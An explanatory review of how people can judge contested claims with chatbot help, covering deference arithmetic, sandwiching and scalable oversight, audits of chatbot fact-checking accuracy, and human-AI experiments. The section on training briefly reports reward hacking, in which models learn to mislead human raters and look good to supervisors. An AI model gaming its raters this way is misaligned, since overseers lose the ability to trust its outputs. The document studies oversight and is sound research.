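# Using generative AI to evaluate contested claims, and checking its verdicts when people cannot

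## The problem of judging claims you cannot check yourself

Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it) answer almost any factual question, including ones people disagree about. A typical answer contains a verdict (that a claim is true, false or undecided) and some reasons for it. Researchers ask whether people who use these answers become better judges of evidence, and how anyone without the relevant expertise can tell that a verdict is right.

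Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some apparent experts said that face masks slow the spread of the virus, while others said that the virus was too small for a mask to stop. Suppose a reader with no training in epidemiology asks a chatbot whether masks slow the spread, and it says yes for three reasons: the virus travels in droplets much larger than itself, masks catch many of these droplets in laboratory tests, and a named review of trials found fewer infections among people who wore masks. The reader can check whether the review exists and reports that result, and she can notice if the reply contradicts itself. But the verdict depends mostly on things she cannot judge: whether the trials measured the right outcome, whether a better review found the opposite, and how far findings from hospital wards apply to a crowded bus.

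In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) calls a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot know whether it is true, and exoteric otherwise. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements. Even a layperson who accepts every premise is badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

Asking the chatbot to explain its verdict is of limited help, because the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They propose checking the content of the explanation instead, and they count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim. In their example, a conference schedule has to meet J requirements. If the schedule contains a conflict, checking one requirement at random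 will expose it with a probability of at least 1/J. Looking up the review on masks has no known chance of exposing a wrong verdict, because a wrong verdict can rest on a real citation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even when every sentence is true, the framing of the evidence can shape how the person checking it interprets it.

### Three kinds of contested claim

A factual claim is contested when people dispute it, whether or not experts agree about it. Claims about masks are contested in three different ways. Specialists agree that a well-fitted respirator filters out most airborne particles, though part of the public doubts it. Specialists disagree about how much mask mandates reduced infections across whole populations. And the claim that schools were right to require masks depends partly on values, because no trial can determine how to weigh infections against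 the burden on children.

Most experiments use claims that experts have settled, because scoring verdicts requires ground truth, the answer that a study treats as correct. For instance, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged cases such as news headlines, suspected deepfakes, skin lesions and hotel reviews, with and without AI advice. The researchers had the correct answers for all ten. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model.

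A model's accuracy on settled claims could overstate its accuracy on claims that specialists dispute. Its training text probably repeats the answer to a settled question many times, but it contains both sides of a disputed one. Claims that involve values pose a more basic problem, because people may disagree about what would make a verdict right.

### Deference and discernment

The reader who asks about masks may only want the right verdict, and for that she can rely on the word of a reliable source. Or she may want to become a better judge of evidence. For that she needs discernment, which is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, or right AI verdicts from wrong ones. Discernment is different from a general readiness to believe.

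Philosophers writing about conflicting experts have tended to favour a form of deference. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says you can assess the issue yourself or assess the reliability of the people who testify. It calls the first option "extremely unpromising" because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman accordingly lists evidence about the experts: how they perform in argument, whether other experts agree, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

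Some of this evidence transfers poorly to chatbots. Goldman allows that an expert who rebuts every objection probably knows more than a rival who rebuts none, but he warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect only polish. Chatbots give polished answers to nearly everything. Agreement can also mislead. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers add nothing to his credibility if they would have believed him whether he was right or wrong. Several chatbots that learned from overlapping text may be more like those followers than like independent witnesses.

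People seem to treat agreement between an AI system's assessments as confirmation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system. The system assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its specifications, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers chose the cars so that this verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that the verdict was right. Yet when the assessments agreed, showing them to participants raised acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. The effect may be larger or smaller for claims that people care about, since few have strong convictions about the price of a used car.

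### The arithmetic of deference

Suppose an AI judges 100 yes-or-no claims and gets 80 right. A reader who accepts every verdict also gets 80 right. A second reader examines each verdict. She wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones, which leaves her with 72 correct answers, and she catches 30% of the 20 wrong ones, which adds 6. She gets 78 right, fewer than the first reader, even though she is discerning enough to reject wrong verdicts at three times the rate of right ones.

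In general, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of wrong verdicts that the reader catches, and *w* the share of right verdicts that she rejects. Her score is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

and a reader who accepts everything scores *a*. Checking therefore pays only if

r(1 − a) > w·a

or, put differently, if *r/w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The bar rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | How many times more readily the reader must reject wrong verdicts than right ones | Share of wrong verdicts she must catch if she rejects 10% of right ones |
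|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 | more than 10% |
| 60% | more than 1.5 | more than 15% |
| 75% | more than 3 | more than 30% |
| 80% | more than 4 | more than 40% |
| 90% | more than 9 | more than 90% |
| 95% | more than 19 | impossible |

The formula holds for yes-or-no claims, where rejecting a wrong verdict leaves only the right one. If the reader may also end up undecided, catching an error does not by itself give her the correct answer, so checking helps her less.

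In the used-car experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict. To do better, they needed to reject wrong verdicts at more than three times the rate at which they rejected right ones. They rejected about 39% of the wrong verdicts (9.7% of all trials) and about 28% of the right ones (20.8% of all trials), a ratio of 1.4, and scored about 64%.

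Berger and colleagues also account for the reader's prior opinion. They assume that nobody changes her mind when the AI agrees with her, so the AI can change her answer only when they disagree. Across their ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person had started out wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person had started out right, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. Out of every 100 cases, people therefore rejected about 14 right verdicts while avoiding about 10 wrong ones.

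To explain such results, the researchers use two measures from signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish signals from noise. The first, *d′*, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The second, *c*, measures her general tendency to accept or refuse advice, whether right or wrong. A change in *c* alone can raise her accuracy, even if she gets no better at telling right advice from wrong. This is roughly what happened with the used cars. Between the plainest display of advice and the fullest one, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the share of wrong verdicts that participants caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If the researchers had reported only accuracy, this would have looked like better judgement. Accepting an AI's wrong verdict is over-reliance, even when overall accuracy is high. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not count such compliance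 as appropriate reliance, which it defines as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

Discernment matters even if deference scores higher. A reader who always defers accepts all 20 errors in the example, and everyone who defers to the same system tends to make the same errors. Such a reader also has no way of noticing when the system handles a subject badly or when somebody has tampered with it. The most serious problem is that the argument for deference depends on *a*, the AI's accuracy. If someone has measured that accuracy on similar claims and found it high, the case for accepting the AI's verdicts is strong, but without a measurement the reader has to guess the value of *a*.

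### Testing a helper without the answers

Measuring *a* requires ground truth, which people lack where they most need help. Goldman finds the same circularity in track records, which he thinks may be a layperson's best evidence about an expert. It seems that a layperson must already know the answers before they can tell how often an expert has been right.

Goldman's solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, when anyone can. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. A forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right must have a method that works, and a novice can see this without understanding the method. Repairs offer the same kind of proof, because the customer can see that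 the air conditioner runs again. Goldman adds that many such questions have countless possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Flipping a coin gets about half of yes-or-no claims right, so a track record built on them has to be longer to be equally strong evidence.

Many contested claims are never settled by an observable event. For example, nobody can rerun 2020 without mask mandates to see what would have changed. To rely on a helper's judgment of such claims, a reader has to assume that a helper who does well on claims with known answers also does well on claims without them.

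The usual way to test that assumption is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She suggested placing a model between people who know less than it does about a task and people who know more, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. Her running example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, seemed to have learned enough from medical text to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would, but it did not reliably do so. In a discussion below the post, Cotra endorsed the strict condition that the experts contribute nothing to the training, not even data.

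*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. Non-experts work with an unreliable model until they are convinced it is performing well, and experts score the result only afterwards. Researchers repeat the cycle with better techniques, hoping to find one that non-experts can use correctly the first time without experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, for software development, and measures success by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when they supervise the model.

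Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own trial. They replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. They also told participants the correct answer after each question, and they concede that this removed a major part of the difficulty, which is recognising when a method has become reliable enough to trust. Participants who could chat with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it, but they still sometimes accepted false statements that sounded confident and plausible.

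A deeper limit of sandwiching is that it relies on experts to do the final scoring. When specialists disagree, nobody can do it, and a method's success on settled questions is evidence only by analogy that it works on open ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a basic obstacle, because the tasks that call for such methods are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial remedy for tasks beyond any single expert. It estimates a system's performance from complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A test then needs less ground truth, but somebody still has to know which answers are wrong.

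### The same difficulty in training

Developers face this problem before readers do, when they train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answers they rate highly. If the raters cannot check a claim about mask trials, they reward the answer that looks right to them. A commenter on Cotra's post predicted that this would produce something "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good", and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. Exploiting the judge's errors to raise the reward, instead of doing the task better, is called reward hacking, and researchers have since trained models that learned to mislead their raters. RLHF can also worsen calibration, which is how well the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. Bowman and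 colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and less so afterwards.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the ratings. This saves human labour but leaves open who checks the model's ratings. *Foundational Challenges* warns that a model with hidden biases may supervise badly, and that a more powerful model may exploit it.

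Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. So far it is mainly a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Most experiments involve a judge, a person or weaker model that must decide which answer is correct. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong.

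Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But in the experiments they review, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so *a* is 50%. Accepting every answer then scores no better than chance, and any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improves the result. Users of a chatbot that is right on 80 claims out of 100 will find it much harder to improve on its score, because they can easily lower it by relying on their own judgment.

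## How often AI verdicts on claims are right

Researchers measure the accuracy of AI verdicts by giving a system a set of claims and scoring its answers against ground truth. The results of these audits range from reassuring to alarming, largely because the audits use different claims and count different things as errors.

### When most of the claims are true

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true or false. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the article's finding. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 to 80% with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Both models were free versions, according to *AI gets a D*, a press release from the lead author's university, Washington State.

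Since coin flips would score 50%, the researchers corrected the 2025 score for guessing:

(0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60

ChatGPT's score was 60% of the way from chance to perfect. HealthDay (2026) reported this as a low "D" for judging "scientific or medical" claims, although the hypotheses all came from business journals.

Even the corrected score overstates ChatGPT's performance, because it uses a coin flip as the baseline. In 2025 ChatGPT was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support, so it could reach 80% overall only if at least 76% of all the hypotheses were supported. Answering "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%. With that baseline, the corrected score is at most (0.80 − 0.76) / 0.24, or about 0.17. ChatGPT tended to call hypotheses true and was poor at telling supported ones from unsupported ones.

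The ground truth is also less reliable than it looks, because a single published study can be wrong, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge. The newer of the two models was a small one from 2025, so the 80% figure is now mostly a record of how older models performed.

### When all of the claims are false

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web. NPR did not say which model versions were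 tested.

NPR compared the six chatbots' answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks. It counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the premise. But Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, so NPR did not count the answer as a debunk.

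NPR used a looser test to compare the chatbots with search engines. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries shown above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives. Bing's failed to debunk most of them, though Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

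This test favors search engines because a page passes if it has one sound link, even if the user clicks on a different one. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made the group look worse on Russian propaganda. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

NewsGuard's own earlier audits found more errors. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of cases, from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. A year earlier, chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the questions. Once they could search the web, they answered all of them, sometimes using propaganda sites. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more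 than 28% for 11 chatbots and ten false claims. These figures and NPR's can't be read as a trend because the claims, chatbots and scoring rules differed. For instance, NPR's six chatbots did not include Inflection's.

All of the claims in these audits were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The business hypotheses had the opposite bias, so agreeing tended to raise a chatbot's score. A test of how well a chatbot tells true claims from false ones needs plenty of both, scored separately.

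### A list of errors without a total

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a much more negative analysis in the same month as NPR. Over five months, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about material its staff were checking and recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real picture from the Artemis II mission. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash said a video of Spanish football fans showed a protest in Albania.

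Full Fact did not say how many answers it collected, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Thirty-nine errors would be a poor result in 100 answers but a good one in 2,000.

The task also differed from NPR's because most of Full Fact's cases were images and videos, and the chatbots had to work out whether a picture was fake or where someone filmed a clip. NPR asked in words about events that news outlets had covered. Full Fact also questioned the chatbots twice, once before publishing its own fact-check, when a web search had less to find, and again afterwards. It listed far fewer errors from the second round, although Grok still described an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real.

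### Asking the same question again

Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each hypothesis was true. In 2025 it was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. Its answers on the remaining 13.2% were mixed, and in several cases split evenly between "true" and "false".

The researchers advise managers to repeat important questions, and the benefit can be calculated from their figures. When all ten answers to a question agreed, they were right 84% of the time, barely above the overall 80%. When the answers disagreed, only about 54% of them were right. Repeating a question therefore helps mainly by identifying verdicts to distrust, since agreement adds little reassurance.

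Answers can also change from one day to the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. It scored the answers on accuracy, sourcing, timeliness, consistency and balance. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the sensitive civic questions in the set. The errors were mostly outdated figures, missing caveats and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere.

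TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples of their answers. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days, counting the women's European title, and 2022 on others. In mid-September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

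### Right verdicts and expert reasoning

A small change in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested three models on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific study. Expert reviewers at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had explained what was wrong with each claim. The models received the claim alone, with the full study, or with selected passages from it, along with either short or detailed instructions.

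| Model | Right verdicts, claim alone | Right verdicts, full study, short instructions | Right verdicts, full study, detailed instructions | Right verdicts, selected passages, detailed instructions | Claims with expert-like reasoning (full study, detailed instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 77.0% | 15.5% |
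| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% | 48.0% | 8.3% |

When GPT-5 was given the full study, its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 74.6% after the researchers replaced the short instructions with detailed ones. Under the detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, but more than half of its verdicts were wrong.

All three models did best when they saw no evidence. They may have remembered the published reviews, or they may tend to reject anything that sounds like health misinformation. Because every claim was false, the test cannot separate these explanations from real skill.

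Among the tests that supplied evidence, Qwen3-32B, a small model that anyone can download, had the best verdict score at 77.0%, but its lead is too small to mean much with 84 claims. GPT-5's reasoning matched the experts' about twice as often as Qwen3-32B's did. An explanation had to identify the same fallacy as the expert and support it in a similar way to count as a match. The gap in reasoning is larger than the gap in verdicts, but GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to break down the explanations and as one of three judges of similarity.

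Reasoning can differ from an expert's and still be sound, so the researchers checked whether the lines of reasoning that did not match the experts' reflected the study, addressed the claim and justified the verdict. Including those that did match, between 80% and 87% of each model's lines of reasoning passed. These figures cover only cases where the model reached the right verdict, so they do not measure how convincing its explanations are when it is wrong.

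### Facts, opinions and finer labels

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) is the largest multilingual audit covered here, but the models it tested are now old. It collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages, all rated by fact-checkers between 2007 and 2024, and asked five models to label each claim true or false, or to give no verdict. It used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims into statements of fact and expressions of opinion, such as personal beliefs or evaluations.

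| Model | Accuracy on claims stated as fact | Accuracy on claims expressed as opinion | All claims left without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2% | 77.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% | 25.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% | 36.7% |

Every model did worse on statements of fact. The researchers suspect the models relied on tone and plausibility, which help more with opinionated claims than with precise ones that require specific knowledge.

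GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy, 73.3%, but that figure counts only the claims it judged. It gave a correct verdict on about 42% of all the claims, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, which abstained less often. Which model is the better fact-checker depends on whether a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict.

Scores also fall when the labels are finer. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to reproduce the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, gave more than 6,000 claims on its six-level scale. They used macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds the claims that deserve each rating without giving that rating to others. All six ratings count equally. Models without web search or special reasoning abilities scored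 only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did little better, and web search improved scores moderately.

The score rose to as much as 0.90 when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the right summary and copy the rating. The result suggests that a chatbot can pass on existing fact-checks, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could have checked the claims itself.

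### Political slant

Most tests of political slant do not examine verdicts on factual claims. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers mostly gave models political questionnaires designed for people. The models' answers were usually left of centre. A model could lean left on such a questionnaire and still judge factual claims from both parties equally well.

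DeVerna and colleagues found that models with web search mainly cited sites with liberal audiences, as measured by who had shared each site on Twitter. That could distort verdicts, but it could also reflect which sites publish material relevant to a claim. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 to write passages for and against claims, then used those passages to search for evidence. The model refused one kind of request much more often than the other, but the final verdicts remained stable.

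A newer study counts slant together with other faults. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but about 36% contained a factual error. A direct test of slant would compare error rates on equally difficult claims that favour each side, some true and some false.

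### From audited claims to the reader's own

Like most experiments, audits provide little evidence of how often AI verdicts are right on questions that divide specialists, because fact-checkers choose claims they can settle. Saju and colleagues also removed claims that did not contain enough information to verify.

Audits often test claims with published answers, which a model may have seen in training or may find through search. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers. His work suggests that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. An audit of well-covered falsehoods may therefore overstate how accurate a model would be on a new rumour.

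Saju and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing each model's results on claims from before and after its training data ended. GPT-4o scored 80.5% on the newer claims and 72.6% on the older ones, the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation alone. But memorisation could still have played a part, because some newer claims concerned older events and the developer may have updated the model after the official cut-off.

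Even a reliable average can mislead a reader about a particular verdict, because accuracy can vary widely between groups of claims. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 12.5% of the Dutch claims and 49.9% of the Serbian ones. Its error rate was 5.2% for recent German opinions about health and 67.6% for older Serbian statements of fact about the economy and environment. The wording of an answer may not help the reader judge whether it is right. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said that chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet.

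## Experiments that give people AI verdicts, explanations and evidence

An audit scores an AI system on its own. But people who read the AI's verdicts can reject correct ones or accept wrong ones, so researchers also run experiments in which people judge claims with the AI's help. They can compare the scores of people who have this help with the scores of people working alone and of the AI alone. If people with help beat only the unaided people, they may simply be copying the AI. If they also beat the AI, they have contributed something of their own.

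### Early results

In a 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot's help scored higher than either the chatbot alone or people without help. But they could have learned when to doubt the chatbot from the feedback they got after each question, which someone asking a chatbot about a disputed claim doesn't get.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave some people a model's explanations and others the results of a web search. People with explanations checked claims faster than those with search results and about as accurately, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Asking the model to explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, though people still did no better than with search results.

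### Why a model that caught 90% of false headlines did not help

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a much larger experiment. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some people whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by humans, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), and some could click to reveal ChatGPT's fact-checks.

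ChatGPT sorted the headlines like this:

| | Labelled true | Unsure | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, yet people who had to read its fact-checks were no more discerning than people who saw none. Their discernment, the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones, was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

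The labels explain most of that result. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because its unsure answers often began by saying that the event was possible. Weighting each change by its share of the 20 headlines gives

(4/20 × 12.75) + (2/20 × 9.12) ≈ 3.5

so six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost.

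The 18 correct "false" labels did little to make up for this, and the results for human fact-checks suggest why. Those fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines, not fewer of the false ones. These readers seem to have most needed confirmation that true news was true, and ChatGPT gave it for only three headlines out of 20. Removing the "unsure" label would not have solved the problem, because forcing ChatGPT to choose between "true" and "false" did not make it more accurate overall.

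Distrust of machines is probably not the explanation. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 291 Americans trusted the two kinds of fact-checker about equally. The human fact-checks in the headline experiment were also better than the AI ones, so that experiment mainly compares good fact-checks with poor ones.

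People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks opened slightly more than half of them. They were more likely to believe the false headlines they had checked than those they hadn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labelled them false. DeVerna and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of the fact-checks, because people chose which ones to open. Participants may have checked the headlines they already found believable.

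### A study in which AI help worked

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a better model. The study used 140 claims from Chinese news and rumour-debunking websites, half from before November 2023, when the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4o ended, and half from after. The 48 participants came from four education levels. At each level, three people judged the claims alone, three used the search engine Baidu, three used GPT-4o, and three used GPT-4o with web search.

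| Education | Alone | With web search | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 58.3% / 61.7% | 68.7% / 72.3% | 79.3% / 74.3% | 81.0% / 76.7% |
| Middle school | 65.7% / 66.3% | 76.3% / 76.0% | 82.0% / 77.7% | 82.7% / 79.3% |
| Undergraduate | 71.7% / 72.3% | 82.3% / 79.7% | 84.7% / 78.7% | 86.7% / 85.0% |
| Master's | 73.0% / 72.7% | 85.7% / 82.0% | 85.0% / 82.7% | 87.7% / 86.7% |

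Each cell shows accuracy on the older claims, then on the newer ones. GPT-4o alone scored 78% and 71%. At every level of education, people with GPT-4o were more accurate than both GPT-4o alone and unaided people with the same level of education.

The reasons for the gain probably differed between groups. On the older claims, the elementary school group scored 79.3%, barely more than GPT-4o, so they could have done nearly as well by copying its verdicts. On the newer claims, the master's students scored 82.7%, about ten points more than either unaided master's students or GPT-4o alone, so they must have rejected many of GPT-4o's wrong verdicts while keeping most of the right ones.

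Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently helped more than web search, but search did better in two of the eight comparisons. Each group had three people, so one unusually good or bad judge could reverse the smaller gaps. The gains over unaided judgement are more convincing because they are always at least six points and usually more than ten.

The most obvious difference from the headline experiment is that the AI's verdicts were more accurate. GPT-4o judged 71% to 78% of the claims correctly, while the older ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on 21 of 40 headlines and no clear verdict on 15. The subject matter also differed, since only one of the seven topics in the Chinese study was politics. Guo and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell how often people accepted GPT-4o's errors.

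The study also shows why those errors can be hard to catch. The researchers compared 22,000 explanations from 11 models with evidence from the fact-checking sites and found 4,891 that were flawed. Of these, 4,463 accompanied a wrong verdict. A flawed explanation was therefore a strong sign that the verdict was wrong, but the most common flaw was fabrication, which is difficult to spot without the evidence. For example, one model confirmed a rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. It cited a police report, but the police had found that no such case existed.

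### Passages from the source or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether readers see a source or an AI's account of it, in a study of 162 people in the United States. An AI system had extracted 15 facts from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of these facts with plausible errors. Participants then marked each item as correct or incorrect with the help of the full article, three passages that a search program had picked from it, or an explanation by a language model.

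| Shown to readers | Average time for a correct judgement | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 9% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 16% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 2% | about 40% |

The last two columns are estimates from the study's averages. If 30% of the answers are wrong and readers accept a share *W* of those, then

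share of all answers accepted − accuracy = 0.6*W* − 0.3

People who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of all answers and judged 80.8% correctly. This implies that they caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, so *W* is about 0.6.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. Readers given explanations missed many errors they would otherwise have caught, but they were also much less likely to reject a right answer, and right answers were more than twice as common as wrong ones. All three groups scored above the 70% they would have reached by accepting every answer.

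The experiment's wording probably made the explanations more misleading. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped them more.

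The harm also depended on the type of answer. When the answer was a place or a piece of technology, accuracy was similar in all three groups. When it was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. The group with passages fell in between, and its difference from the full-article group was not statistically significant. A single passage can show where a study took place but may leave out part of what a summary covers.

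### Evidence within reach

People often don't look at the sources they are given. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that in earlier experiments only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links in an AI answer. In their own experiment, they put two evidence documents inside the page, one click away. Of 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

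Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

On average, participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Irons and colleagues found otherwise, but their readers could not open the article to check the explanation. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the explanations quoted the evidence, and participants could look up any quotation they doubted. Some said this was how they noticed errors in the AI's logic.

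The experiment cannot prove that the evidence protected participants, because all of them had access to it. They could also decline a verdict simply by asking for more research, without saying what was wrong. The 36% might have been higher if they had been required to judge each claim true or false.

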